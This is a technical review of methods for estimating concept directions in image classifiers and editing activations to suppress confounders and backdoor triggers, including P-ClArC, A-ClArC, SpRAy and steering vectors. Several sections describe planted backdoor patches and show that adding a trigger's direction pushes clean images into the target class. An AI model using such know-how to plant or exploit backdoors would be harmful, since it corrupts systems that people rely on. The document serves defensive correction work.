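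Pahde and colleagues tested which estimator comes closer to the real shift by inserting artifacts themselves. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC 2019, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one class of a dataset for estimating children's bone age. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak. Since they had every image with and without the concept, they could measure the true change in activation and compare its direction with each estimate. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern-based vector was closer to the true change, while the SVM's vector better separated images with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the axes improved the SVM's estimate, but it remained less accurate than the pattern-based one.

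Some of this advantage is built into the test, which defines the "true" direction as the change in activation when the concept appears. A difference of means estimates that same change. Using the vectors to correct a network provides more independent evidence. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the estimated direction, then measured how much of its decision still depended on the timestamp, using a method that divides a prediction among the pixels. For VGG16, the timestamp's share fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based vector, but only to 54% with the best of four classifier-based vectors.

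Results for other networks were more mixed. When every test image had a timestamp, a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) reached 54% accuracy before correction, 73% with the pattern-based vector and at most 60% with a classifier's vector. But its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based vector, while it stayed at 82% or higher with the others. On brightened bone-age X-rays, the same type of network reached 74% accuracy with a logistic regression vector and 67% with the pattern-based one. Pahde and colleagues suggest that useful signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction.

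The choice therefore depends on the task. A classifier's weights are better for deciding whether an image contains the concept, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge. The difference of means suits editing because it describes the shift that an edit has to reverse. Anders and colleagues, however, used the difference of means only in their two-coordinate illustration, and used an SVM's weights to correct real networks.

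### What else differs between the groups

If something else always accompanies the concept in the examples, no formula can separate the two. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits or ties.

This problem is especially likely with confounders because they usually occur in one class. Suppose the confounded images in the two-axis example all belong to class A, and clean images of class B average (−1, 0.5). If the clean group is half A and half B, its average is (0, 0.5), and the difference of means becomes (1, 4), which leans 14 degrees towards the axis that separates the classes. In their illustration, Anders and colleagues avoid this by comparing images with and without the artifact only within class A.

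Small groups of pictures carry a different risk. Kim and colleagues defined some concepts with as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. A layer may compute thousands of numbers per image, and with so many dimensions a flat boundary can nearly always separate two groups of 30 pictures, even if the groups are random. Separating them is therefore not evidence that the vector means anything.

Kim and colleagues test for this by training the classifier typically 500 times, with a different batch of random pictures each time. For each vector, they compute the share of a class's images for which a small step along the vector raises the class's score. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average share differs from one half. This filters out vectors with no consistent effect on the class. It would not have exposed the pinstripes, because a vector can have a consistent effect and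 still represent something other than the concept it is named after.

### Where the labels come from

The simplest way to label the images is to have a person mark the ones that contain the concept. Delzer and Bender point out that this is often infeasible, although many correction methods assume such labels are available. Once someone has recognised a watermark or a plaster, they can also cut it out and paste it onto clean images, which gives pairs of images with and without it. Pahde and colleagues did this for the plasters, rulers and pen marks in ISIC 2019, which nobody had inserted on purpose. They estimated the outlines of these objects automatically and warn that the outlines were error-prone.

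The direction of a backdoor is harder to find because the model's owner may have no triggered images. An owner who still has the poisoned training set can use the outliers from Tran and colleagues' test as one group. An owner who received only the finished model has to reconstruct the trigger, or wait until someone uses it and collect the suspicious inputs. These inputs have no clean counterparts, and if most of them are stop signs, their average will partly reflect stop signs.

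Ahlers and colleagues try to reduce this error with a second estimate. They corrupt each suspicious image by blurring it, adding noise or compressing it, and average the difference between the activations before and after. They assume that corruption damages a trigger more than it damages the real content, so that this difference is mostly due to the trigger. The final direction is a weighted average of the two estimates:

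$$\hat b = \lambda\,\hat b^{\text{diff}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat b^{\text{aug}}$$

Here $\hat b^{\text{diff}}$ is the difference of group means, $\hat b^{\text{aug}}$ is the average effect of corruption, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The assumption is plausible for a faint pattern, which blur or compression can remove, but it seems less plausible for a large, solid sticker.

### Clustering explanations with SpRAy

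For confounders that nobody has noticed yet, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in the study that found the horse pictures' source tags. It sorts the images of a class by the reasons for the network's answer. Two pictures of horses may look quite different, but if the network relied on the same tag in both, their explanations will look alike. Anders and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet's thousand classes. It works in five steps:

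1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the class, which gives each pixel a share of the credit for the class score.
2. Compare the maps and link each one to the few most similar to it, which produces a network of links (a graph).
3. Turn the graph into coordinates. If $A$ is the matrix of similarities between linked maps and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums, compute the eigenvectors of $L = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each image gets one coordinate from each eigenvector.
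4. Group the images by these coordinates with an ordinary clustering algorithm.
5. Look at the groups that stand apart, and decide whether what their images share is a confounder.

The attribution maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which begins with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to its input $j$ the amount

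$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the input's activation, $w_{jk}$ the weight between them, and $w_{jk}^+$ the same weight with negative values set to zero. With $\gamma = 0$, a neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2, so the total stays the same. A larger $\gamma$ favours inputs that supported the answer over those that opposed it.

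The third step works because $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each separate piece of the graph, and the matching eigenvectors show which images belong together. In real data the pieces are loosely connected, so the eigenvalues are only close to zero. In the original version, a person read the number of groups from a gap in the list of eigenvalues. Doing that for a thousand classes would be laborious, so Anders and colleagues added a score, $\tau$, based on how far apart the groups are compared with the spread inside each. They average the score over several choices for the number of groups and rank the classes by the result. A person still has to inspect the top-ranked classes. Membership in a suspicious group then serves as the label for estimating a direction.

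Anders and colleagues first tried this on the ten digit classifiers from the coloured-digit experiment, with four links per map and two groups. The score was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. Five of those six networks had done worst on coloured test images. The sixth, for the digit 1, was a partial false alarm, because colour confused that network much less. The score was correctly near zero for the digits 2 and 4, whose networks had hardly learned the colour. It clearly missed the problem with the digit 8, whose network often answered "8" for coloured images of other digits.

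In that experiment, the researchers knew that colour was the confounder and kept the red, green and blue channels of each attribution map separate. Analysts often add the channels together, and someone who did not know the confounder was colour might have done so and lost some of the evidence.

On ImageNet, the researchers ranked the classes for VGG16 and checked 103 of them by eye: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score predicted well which classes contained a confounder. In the other two samples it did no better than chance. The researchers judged what counted as a confounder, so the check depends on their reading of the class names. A high score seems to be a good reason to look at a class, but some of the lowest-ranked classes also contained a confounder.

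A group that stands out is not necessarily a confounder. In the class "swimming trunks", the two groups that stood out most were good pictures of swimming trunks, and the group of bare upper bodies came third out of 32. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy also struggles when features are complex or when very few images lack the confounder, but they know of no broadly suitable alternative except manual labelling. They ran the methods that need labels with both true labels and SpRAy's labels to see how much SpRAy's errors affect correction.

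### Why the layer matters

A single vector can describe a concept only if the concept shifts activations in roughly the same way for every image, and whether it does depends on the layer. A white patch in a fixed corner changes the same pixels each time, so its direction is fairly consistent from the start. A warp may brighten a given pixel by 10 in one image and darken it by 10 in the next, so its changes average to zero and it has no consistent direction at the pixel level. It gains one only in a layer that responds to the warp itself. In Ahlers and colleagues' experiments, the layer at which subtraction worked best varied with the type of attack.

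Confounders show a similar pattern. Anders and colleagues computed the SpRAy score at the input and at several layers of VGG16. The score was highest at the input for "laptop" and "mountain bike", whose confounders (the lid and the grey border) are nearly fixed patterns of pixels. For "swimming trunks", it peaked at an intermediate layer, which makes sense because the confounder, a man's upper body, has no fixed pixel pattern. Three classes are too few to establish a rule, but a later experiment with fine-tuning gave similar results. The outlines of jigsaw pieces were easiest to unlearn at the input, and the heads of shop mannequins were easiest to unlearn at the deepest layer tested.

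Some concepts may have no good direction at any of the layers tried. In the class "ocarina" (a small wind instrument), fine-tuning against the estimated vector did not stop the network from relying on a coloured pattern. Anders and colleagues suspect that the pattern varied too much between images, or that their examples did not define it precisely enough.

The last layer may be a poor choice for finding the trigger's direction because its activations mostly encode the predicted class. A stop sign with the trigger and a genuine speed-limit sign are both classified as "speed limit", so the trigger's direction is likely to overlap more with the target class's direction in layers closer to the output. Editing activations along the trigger's direction could then also affect genuine members of that class.

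The direction found for a concept can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. Kim and colleagues treat a convolutional layer as one long vector with a number for every channel at every position, so a watermark in the left corner changes different numbers than the same watermark in the right corner. Averaging each channel over all positions removes this difference but dilutes the effect of a small mark. If a patch changes 4 of 196 positions, its effect on the average is about a fiftieth of its effect at those positions.

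### Moving activations along a trigger direction

A direction can describe the data accurately without influencing the network's prediction. To test its influence, one can move a clean image's activation along the direction and see whether the prediction changes. Abad and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a white 3 by 3 pixel patch in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images. They worked at the last layer before the class scores, where each image is a vector of 512 numbers, one per channel, averaged over all positions. The direction $d$ was the difference between the average activations of the same correctly classified images with and without the patch, scaled to length one.

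For each of 100 clean images they measured $s$, the distance by which the patch moved that image's activation. They then computed the class scores from

$$a(x) + \alpha\, s\, d$$

for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.5. At $\alpha = 1$ the activation has moved as far as the real trigger would have moved it, but along the common direction and not the image's own. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at $\alpha = 0$ to about 90% at $\alpha = 0.6$, and was close to 100% at $\alpha = 1$. Images differed most between 0.3 and 0.7, but all of them ended up in the target class.

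So the same vector can reproduce the effect of the patch for every image, without the patch. If each image needed its own direction, the average would not have worked for all of them, and projecting out or subtracting a fixed vector would probably fail.

The smooth rise in probability, which Abad and colleagues also take as evidence that the direction captures the backdoor's mechanism, is less convincing. Any direction that favours the target class strongly enough would produce a similar rise, whether or not it is related to a trigger. Only one multiplication by weights and the softmax function remain after this layer, so each class's score changes linearly with $\alpha$, and softmax turns that linear change into an S-shaped curve. For example, if the target class starts 6 points behind its only rival and the full movement puts it 9 points ahead, its probability is 0.2% at the start, 50%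 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 95% at $\alpha = 0.6$.

A network without a backdoor probably also has directions like that, such as the one from the average of all other images to the average of the target class. Abad and colleagues report no comparison with such directions for this test, or with random directions of the same length. Without these comparisons, we can't tell from the result whether the direction is specific to the backdoor or is an ordinary class direction. The test also covers only one network and one kind of trigger, a fixed patch, which is among the easiest to describe with a single vector.

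Subtracting the average shift from triggered images could fail to restore the right answer even when adding it to clean images reliably produces the wrong one. A triggered image's activation may differ from its clean version's in other ways that support the target class, or the patch may have covered something the network needed to classify the image correctly.

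## Suppressing a confounder by projection

Subtracting an average shift moves every activation by the same amount, although a confounder may have moved some further than others. A projection edit adapts the amount to each image. It computes how far the image's activation lies along the concept direction and moves it to the position typical of clean images. Anders and colleagues built their correction method, Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), on this edit.

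### Deriving the edit

Let $a$ be an activation and $v$ the concept direction, scaled to length one. Any activation is the sum of a part along $v$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$a = (v^\top a)\,v + (I - vv^\top)\,a$$

The number $v^\top a$ is the component along $v$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The edit keeps the right-angled part and replaces the component along $v$ with that of a reference point $z$:

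$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

Anders and colleagues set $z$ to the mean activation of images without the confounder. They get $v$ from a support vector machine, as described earlier.

They had also considered a more ambitious approach, a function that turns a confounded image back into its clean version. This can't work in general, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath it. The projection instead gives every image the same component along $v$, so the later layers can no longer use that component to tell images apart.

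*From Hope to Safety* (2023) writes the edit as an addition, which makes it easier to compare with subtracting a fixed vector. In the notation used here, it is

$$h(a) = a + \gamma(a)\,v, \qquad \gamma(a) = v^\top(z - a)$$

Suppose clean images have a component of 0.5 along $v$, a faint watermark raises it to 2.5, and a bold one raises it to 4.5. The edit then moves the image with the faint watermark by −2 along $v$ and the image with the bold one by −4, and leaves the clean images unchanged.

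This method assumes that every other concept lies in directions orthogonal to $v$, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If it holds, clean images barely vary along $v$ and the edit hardly changes them. But if a useful concept has a component along $v$, the edit erases that component from every image, even those without the confounder. Delzer and Bender add that a confounder for one class can be valid evidence for another. For example, water in the background should not decide whether a bird is a waterbird, but it is good evidence that a landscape is a lake. A single projection suppresses it in both cases. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) responds to such problems by choosing, for each image, which confounders to suppress.

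### Folding the edit into the next layer

If the next operation multiplies the activation by weights $W$ and adds constants $b$, the projection can become part of it:

$$W h(a) + b = \underbrace{W(I - vv^\top)}_{W'}\,a + \underbrace{b + W vv^\top z}_{b'}$$

In the earlier logistic regression example, with coordinates (artifact, signal), the confounded model had weights (1, 2) and $b = 0$, and it wrongly assigned the class B point at (3, −1) to class A. The direction $v$ is (1, 0), and the clean class A points lie at (0, 1), so $v^\top z$ is 0. The new weights are (0, 2), and $b'$ is still 0. The sum for the class B point is now −2, so the model correctly assigns it to class B. Points without the artifact keep their old sums.

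In the two-coordinate illustration by Anders and colleagues, the corrected boundary ignores the artifact but ends up closer to class A than to class B. This happens because the tilted boundary already passed closer to the clean class A points, and the edit is designed to preserve the model's outputs for those points. Taking $z$ as the mean of all class A points, with and without the artifact, moves the boundary towards the middle but changes the outputs for clean points.

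In a convolutional network, the owner can't fold the projection into the filters if $v$ has a separate number for every channel at every position, because the filters are small and stay the same across the image. The owner would have to replace the convolution with a much larger matrix or, as Anders and colleagues did, keep the projection as an extra step. If $v$ has only one number per channel, the owner can fold the projection into the filters, apart from small differences at the image border.

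### The two-axis example, continued

In the earlier example of a layer with two numbers per image, the first number helped the network recognise the true class and the second responded to the confounder. Clean images had a mean activation of $z$ = (1, 0.5). A confounded image might have activation $x$ = (2, 4).

The difference of means gave the direction (0, 1). The image has a component of 4 along this direction and the clean average has 0.5, so the edit moves the image by −3.5 along it. This produces (2, 0.5) and leaves the useful first number unchanged.

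The classifier's direction was (0.6, 0.8). The image's component is now 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, and the clean average's is 1.0. The edit therefore moves the image by −3.4 along (0.6, 0.8):

$$(2,\,4) - 3.4 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (-0.04,\,1.28)$$

The same calculation for two other images gives:

| | Before the edit | Projection along (0, 1) | Projection along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded image $x$ | (2, 4) | (2, 0.5) | (−0.04, 1.28) |
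| Average confounded image | (1, 4.5) | (1, 0.5) | (−0.92, 1.94) |
| A clean image | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (1.64, 0.02) |

An edit that uses the classifier's direction destroys the useful number and leaves part of the confounder in place. If the classes average 1 and −1 on the first axis, as in the variant with two classes, $x$ ends up almost exactly between them. The average confounded image belongs to class A but ends up next to class B's average. The edit changes even the clean image.

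The example is deliberately extreme, with strongly correlated numbers and only two dimensions, but the support vector machines that P-ClArC uses can make the same error.

### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues first tested P-ClArC on Colored MNIST, their set of coloured handwritten digits. They applied the projection either to the input or after the first convolutional layer. They coloured none, half or all of the test images, regardless of the digit, and averaged the results over the ten confounders.

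The paper presents these accuracies as charts. The edited network did better than the original on coloured images, and its advantage grew with the share of images that were coloured. But its accuracy still fell somewhat as that share increased, so the edit reduced the influence of colour without eliminating it. The benefit also varied a lot between digits. The researchers suggest that a direction estimated from pictures of one digit may not describe colour as well in pictures of others.

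As a control, they projected out random vectors, and accuracy dropped sharply. They take this as evidence that the estimated directions are meaningful, but the size of the drop is odd. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 numbers, so projecting out a random direction of length one would typically move the image by only about 2% of its distance from $z$, which should hardly affect accuracy. Perhaps the random vectors were not scaled to length one, in which case the formula is no longer a projection and can distort an image badly. If so, the control is weak evidence that the estimated directions are meaningful.

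### ImageNet and skin lesions

Some confounders, such as a shop mannequin's head, are harder to add to a test image than a colour. For these, Anders and colleagues added the estimated vector $v$ directly to the activations of all test images and checked whether the projection restored the original scores.

Taken alone, this test is circular. Whatever $v$ represents, the projection cancels any multiple of it:

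$$h(a + cv) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + c\,(v - v\,v^\top v) + vv^\top z = h(a)$$

because $v^\top v = 1$. Even a meaningless vector would pass. The researchers recognised the problem and made two further checks. They tested whether adding $v$ shifts the scores towards the class that contains the confounder, and they used attribution maps to see which parts of real pictures the vector and the edit affected.

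On ImageNet, they edited VGG16 at the input and at layers 4 and 10 of its convolutional part, using test images from 100 classes. They report class scores before softmax, divided by each image's largest absolute score. For the mannequin heads in the class "stole", adding the vector at layer 4 lowered the average score of the true class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. After the projection, the scores were 0.87 and 0.11. On unaltered images, the edit changed the average scores by at most 0.03 and barely changed accuracy.

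The maps for real pictures were more mixed. The best layer again depended on the confounder:

- For the laptop lids, the projection at layer 4 mainly reduced the network's use of the lid's outline. At layer 10, it also reduced the use of whatever picture was printed on the lid.
- For the bare upper bodies in "swimming trunks", layer 10 worked better, and the network relied more on the trunks themselves afterwards.
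- For the rounded corners of some "stole" pictures, the edit at layer 10 mostly suppressed a blue stole, while the corners gained importance. Every example with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the pictures could not separate the two.

These observations come from three example pictures per confounder. They show that the edit can act on the intended feature, but not how often it corrects a wrong answer.

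The skin lesion experiment on ISIC 2019 followed the same plan, with the colourful plasters as the confounder. The researchers measured the average probability of the true class and of "mole", the class in which the plasters occur:

| Layer of the edit | Class | Unaltered images | Vector added | Vector added, then projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | True class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Input | Mole | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
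| 4 | True class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | True class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 10 | Mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At the input, adding the vector made the network less likely to predict "mole", so the vector probably does not represent plasters there. The projection still restored most of the true class's probability, as expected from the algebra. At layers 4 and 10, adding the vector made the network more likely to predict "mole".

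The recovery falls slightly short of the original values, perhaps partly because of how the researchers added the vector. They describe mixing it with the activation in equal parts, which halves everything else in the activation, and the projection can't undo this. The probabilities are also higher than one would expect on new patients because the researchers measured them on the whole training set.

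In three real pictures of moles with plasters, the edit at layer 10 made the network rely less on the plaster and more on the mole. The edit at layer 4 often made it rely less on the mole too. None of these tests used a picture of a real plaster next to a melanoma, which is the dangerous case. The results make it plausible that the edit would help a patient with both, but this remains untested.

### Shirt collars and gender

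Anders and colleagues trained a VGG16 network to predict gender on Adience, a collection of everyday photographs of faces, and it reached 94% accuracy. Shirt collars in Adience are common on men and rare on women, and the network used them as a sign of "male". To estimate $v$, the researchers picked photographs of men with and without a collar.

Adding the vector at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. The projection then lowered it to 0.40. The researchers suggest that it fell below the original 0.51 either because the network relied heavily on collars or because the vector also contained other features of the men in the examples. The attribution maps support the second explanation because they show that the edit also suppressed uncovered ears. Mixing the vector and activation equally could be another cause.

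Adience is also the one dataset for which the paper reports how the projection changed individual answers on unaltered photographs:

| Layer of the edit | Men: errors corrected | Men: correct answers lost | Women: errors corrected | Women: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The percentages of corrected errors make the edit look better than it is, because the network made few errors to begin with. If there were 500 men and 500 women, and the network classified 94% of each group correctly, the edit at layer 10 would correct between three and four errors and introduce about six new ones. Anders and colleagues report that overall accuracy did fall.

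The edit was meant to help women, but it turned more correct answers into errors for women than for men and corrected a smaller share of women's errors. For women with collars, it did not reliably reduce the collar's importance, and in one case it increased it. The vector also responded to the outline of long hair and to a pearl necklace. The researchers attribute these problems to the examples, which came only from men.

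The reference point may have made matters worse. If $z$ is also an average over men without collars, the projection gives every woman the average component along $v$ of collarless men. If women normally lie lower along $v$, this would push them towards "male". The paper does not test this or report accuracy separately for women with collars, which would best show whether the edit worked.

### Adding the confounder to every class

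Anders and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC), which adds the confounder to every class. The confounder then no longer helps to predict the label, and further training can reduce the network's reliance on it. At an inner layer, A-ClArC uses the same formula as P-ClArC, except that $z$ is the mean over the images with the confounder. For simple confounders, they pasted the watermark or pattern into the images instead.

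This variant can't work without training. In the logistic regression example, it would move a clean class B point from (0, −1) to (3, −1), which the confounded model assigns to class A. Delzer and Bender explain that the same would happen to the rest of class B. P-ClArC avoids this problem when the confounder occurs in only one class, because it moves images to a region where the model already gives the right answers. With other distributions of the confounder, P-ClArC may also need further training. When either method is trained, the layers before the edit must stay fixed, or the confounder could move to a new direction that $v$ doesn't describe.

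A-ClArC worked very well on Colored MNIST. Colouring every test image reduced the accuracy of the worst original network from about 99% to about 10%. The researchers trained each network for another ten passes through the data, with a fifth of the images of every digit coloured. Afterwards, all ten networks did almost as well when every test image was coloured as they did on the usual test images. This is stronger evidence than a test that adds $v$ to activations, because the colour was in the images themselves.

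On ImageNet, ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to success, because the confounders help the network there. Losing the association with Chinese characters should make "carton" harder to recognise in pictures that contain them. Anders and colleagues therefore used the test described earlier, with a confounder pasted into every image, and compared A-ClArC with a control network that had only ordinary further training:

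- With jigsaw outlines, which made the control's accuracy collapse, A-ClArC reached about 50%.
- With the Chinese characters from the carton pictures, A-ClArC was clearly better than the control.
- With mannequin heads, it was slightly better.
- With the garbage truck watermark and the rounded corners, which barely affected the control, there was little or no difference.

Accuracy on unmodified test images did not visibly decline in any of these cases. Projection only weakened the association for jigsaw outlines, although part of the remaining loss in accuracy may come from the outlines covering the picture.

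The researchers repeated the experiment at inner layers, mixing $v$ into half of the training activations. At the best layer for each confounder, accuracy with $v$ added nearly matched accuracy without it. But here they trained and tested with the same vector, so the result shows that the networks learned to ignore $v$, though they may not have learned to ignore the confounder.

Anders and colleagues describe A-ClArC as unlearning and P-ClArC as mere suppression. Only A-ClArC lets the network adjust its weights and rely more on other features, so they did not expect projection alone to improve how well a model generalises. They thought it was useful partly because it gives a fairer estimate of how well the model performs without the confounder.

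### Steering vectors in vision transformers

Later results suggest that this was too pessimistic. In *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) raised worst-group accuracy on three image datasets by applying a projection to vision transformers without further training. They borrowed the idea from work on language models, where researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a "steering vector" to its activations or removing one.

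Their vector $r$ is the difference between the average activations of two groups in the same class, one overrepresented and one underrepresented. For blond hair in CelebA, for example, the groups are blond women and blond men. The paper's abstract describes subtracting this vector from the residual stream, but its formula is a projection:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. This is the edit from the start of this section with $z = 0$. In the two-axis example, it would turn (2, 4) into (2, 0) instead of (2, 0.5). Setting the component to zero avoids having to decide which group counts as clean, which is useful when the choice is between two backgrounds or two genders. However, zero may be far from the activations of either group.

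Gupta and colleagues tried two versions. In the single-direction version, they computed $r$ for the [CLS] token at each layer, chose the vector that worked best on a validation set, and removed it from every token at every layer. In the full version, they computed and removed a separate direction at each token position in each layer.

| Dataset and class used for the vector | Edit | Worst group | Average |
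|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 62.5% | 89.4% |
| Waterbirds, waterbird class | Single direction | 75.9% | 92.3% |
| Waterbirds, waterbird class | Full | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Waterbirds, landbird class | Single direction | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds, landbird class | Full | 84.0% | 92.5% |
| CelebA | None | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| CelebA, blond class | Single direction | 64.8% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond class | Full | 62.2% | 93.5% |
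| UTKFace | None | 74.3% | 84.5% |
| UTKFace, male class | Single direction | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| UTKFace, male class | Full | 51.0% | 74.4% |
| UTKFace, female class | Single direction | 76.5% | 86.1% |
| UTKFace, female class | Full | 47.1% | 79.2% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, every edit raised worst-group accuracy by at least 13 percentage points, and average accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. These groups consist of ordinary test images, so the test avoids the circularity of adding a vector and then removing it. But even after the best edit, worst-group accuracy was still about 8 points below average accuracy on Waterbirds and 29 points below on CelebA, so the models probably still rely on the background or on gender to some extent.

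In UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the task was to predict gender, and age was the confounder. Projecting out the single direction helped a little, but the full version cut worst-group accuracy by more than 23 points. Gupta and colleagues do not explain why. The full version may remove too much. In a model with 12 layers and 197 tokens, it would project out 2,364 directions, some of which may overlap with features the network needs to recognise gender. Age and gender both affect the whole face, so their directions could be harder to separate than those of a bird and its background.

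The smaller gains are also uncertain, because the paper gives a single figure for each setting and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The same table contains errors in its rows for MultiNLI, a text dataset. The figures for the unedited model are identical to those for CelebA, and one edit has a worst-group accuracy above its average, which is impossible. These errors don't directly affect the image results, but they are a reason to replicate them.

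## Damage to useful features, and comparison with retraining

A projection edit acts on every image the network processes, including those without the confounder. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva and colleagues found that, in their worst case, suppressing ten confounders at once cut a bird classifier's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%. They propose applying the edit only to images that seem to need it. Another option is to train the network further, and Delzer and Bender compared several methods for doing so.

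### How a projection harms clean images

Projecting out the concept direction $v$ harms useful features that overlap with it. Some overlap because they resemble the confounder. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. Stripes also activate the hurdle direction, so projecting it out may make it harder for the classifier to tell zebras from horses.

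Other useful features are unrelated to the confounder but still have a direction that overlaps with $v$. Let $u$ be such a feature's direction, scaled to length one, and let $c = u^\top v$ be the cosine of the angle between the two. If the feature used to shift activations by $u$, then after the projection it shifts them by

$$(I - vv^\top)\,u = u - c\,v$$

The component of this new shift along $u$ is $1 - c^2$. A feature with a cosine of 0.3 therefore keeps 91% of its effect along its own direction, while a feature with a cosine of 0.6 keeps 64% and one with a cosine of 0.9 keeps only 19%.

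### Overlap in trained networks

Bareeva and colleagues tested three kinds of network (ResNet-18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0) on three problems:

- A backdoor in a classifier of computer-rendered birds from two classes. The researchers put a green box into a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled those images as class 1.
- Confounders in a similar classifier with ten classes. Half of the class 0 images contained between one and ten particular background objects that appeared in no other class.
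- Plasters, skin-marker lines and bright reflections in the skin lesion photographs of ISIC 2019.

They estimated the directions under favourable conditions, using the pattern-based vector and pairs of images with and without the artifact. For the green box in ResNet-18, the vector had an average cosine of 0.82 with the activation shifts the box caused, compared with 0.10 for a classifier's weights. With only images from the training data and no pairs, the vector's cosine fell to 0.56. For the plasters in EfficientNet-B0, it fell from 0.45 with pairs to −0.08 without them, so a model owner without pairs would have had no useful direction.

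Even the good directions overlapped with valid features. In the backdoored ResNet-18, clean images of class 1, the target class, had clearly higher components along the box's direction than clean images of class 0. In the skin lesion network, pale skin and white patches on the skin produced high components along the direction for reflections.

The projection then caused a lot of damage. The table gives clean accuracy before and after the researchers applied it to every image, without further training:

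| Problem | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with a backdoor | 98.8% → 40.1% | 98.8% → 59.9% | 99.4% → 91.6% |
| Birds with ten confounders | 93.3% → 3.6% | 91.8% → 4.6% | 86.6% → 10.7% |
| Skin lesions | 83.3% → 61.0% | 79.5% → 63.8% | 85.3% → 51.5% |

Some of these results are even worse than the percentages suggest, because they match what a network would score by giving every image the same answer. The backdoor test set had 100 birds per class, and the reported percentages fit a split in which 33 of the class 0 birds had the box and 67 did not. A network that always answered "class 0" would be right on 67 of the 167 clean images (40.1%) and on all the images with the box, which is exactly how ResNet-18 scored. VGG16 scored 59.9% on clean images and 0% on images with the box, the same as a network that always answered "class 1".

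A likely explanation is that the box's direction carried most of the information separating the two classes. The projection gives all images the same component along that direction, so they end up on the same side of the decision boundary. The side depends on the reference point.

EfficientNet-B0 seems to have collapsed in the same way on skin lesions. Its average F1 score over the eight classes, which weights rare and common classes equally, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. A network would get that score by labeling every image a mole if slightly more than half of the images were moles.

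### Several confounders at once

Suppressing several confounders together can remove more than their individual directions. If the $k$ directions are the columns of a matrix $V$, the edit becomes

$$h(a) = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z)$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without any of the confounders. This fixes the component along every combination of the directions, including their differences.

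Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the problem with three-dimensional points. Clean class 1 points centre on (0, 8, 0), those with one artifact on (1, 8, 8), and those with another on (1, 1, 8). Class 2 centres on (6, 1, 1). The two artifact directions are therefore about (1, 0, 8) and (1, −7, 8). They differ only in the second coordinate, which also helps separate clean class 1 points (8) from class 2 (1). Projecting out both directions moves the centre of class 2 to about (5.8, 8, −0.7). In the experiment, many class 2 points crossed the decision boundary, so the network misclassified them.

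The ten background objects in the bird experiment may have caused similar damage. VGG16's clean accuracy declined as the researchers suppressed more of them.

### Applying the edit only when a condition holds

The remedy that Bareeva and colleagues propose is called reactive correction, or R-ClArC. The network first processes the image as usual. A rule then decides which confounders to suppress, if any, and the later layers run again on the edited activation. The researchers tested three rules:

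- Edit if the network predicts a class that the confounder is associated with.
- Edit if a separate classifier detects the confounder.
- Edit only if both conditions hold.

They also suggest finer rules, such as checking whether the confounder contributed to the answer or asking an expert, but did not test them.

With the rule that requires both conditions, clean accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the unedited network on all three problems. This is not surprising, since the edit now skips most clean images. Whether it still corrects the images that do contain the artifact is a separate matter. For the backdoor, the results were as follows, with clean accuracy first and recovered accuracy second:

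| Images edited | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% / 12.1% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| All | 40.1% / 100% | 59.9% / 0% | 91.6% / 3.0% |
| Network predicts class 1 | 40.1% / 100% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| Classifier detects the box | 97.6% / 97.0% | 95.2% / 3.0% | 99.4% / 3.0% |
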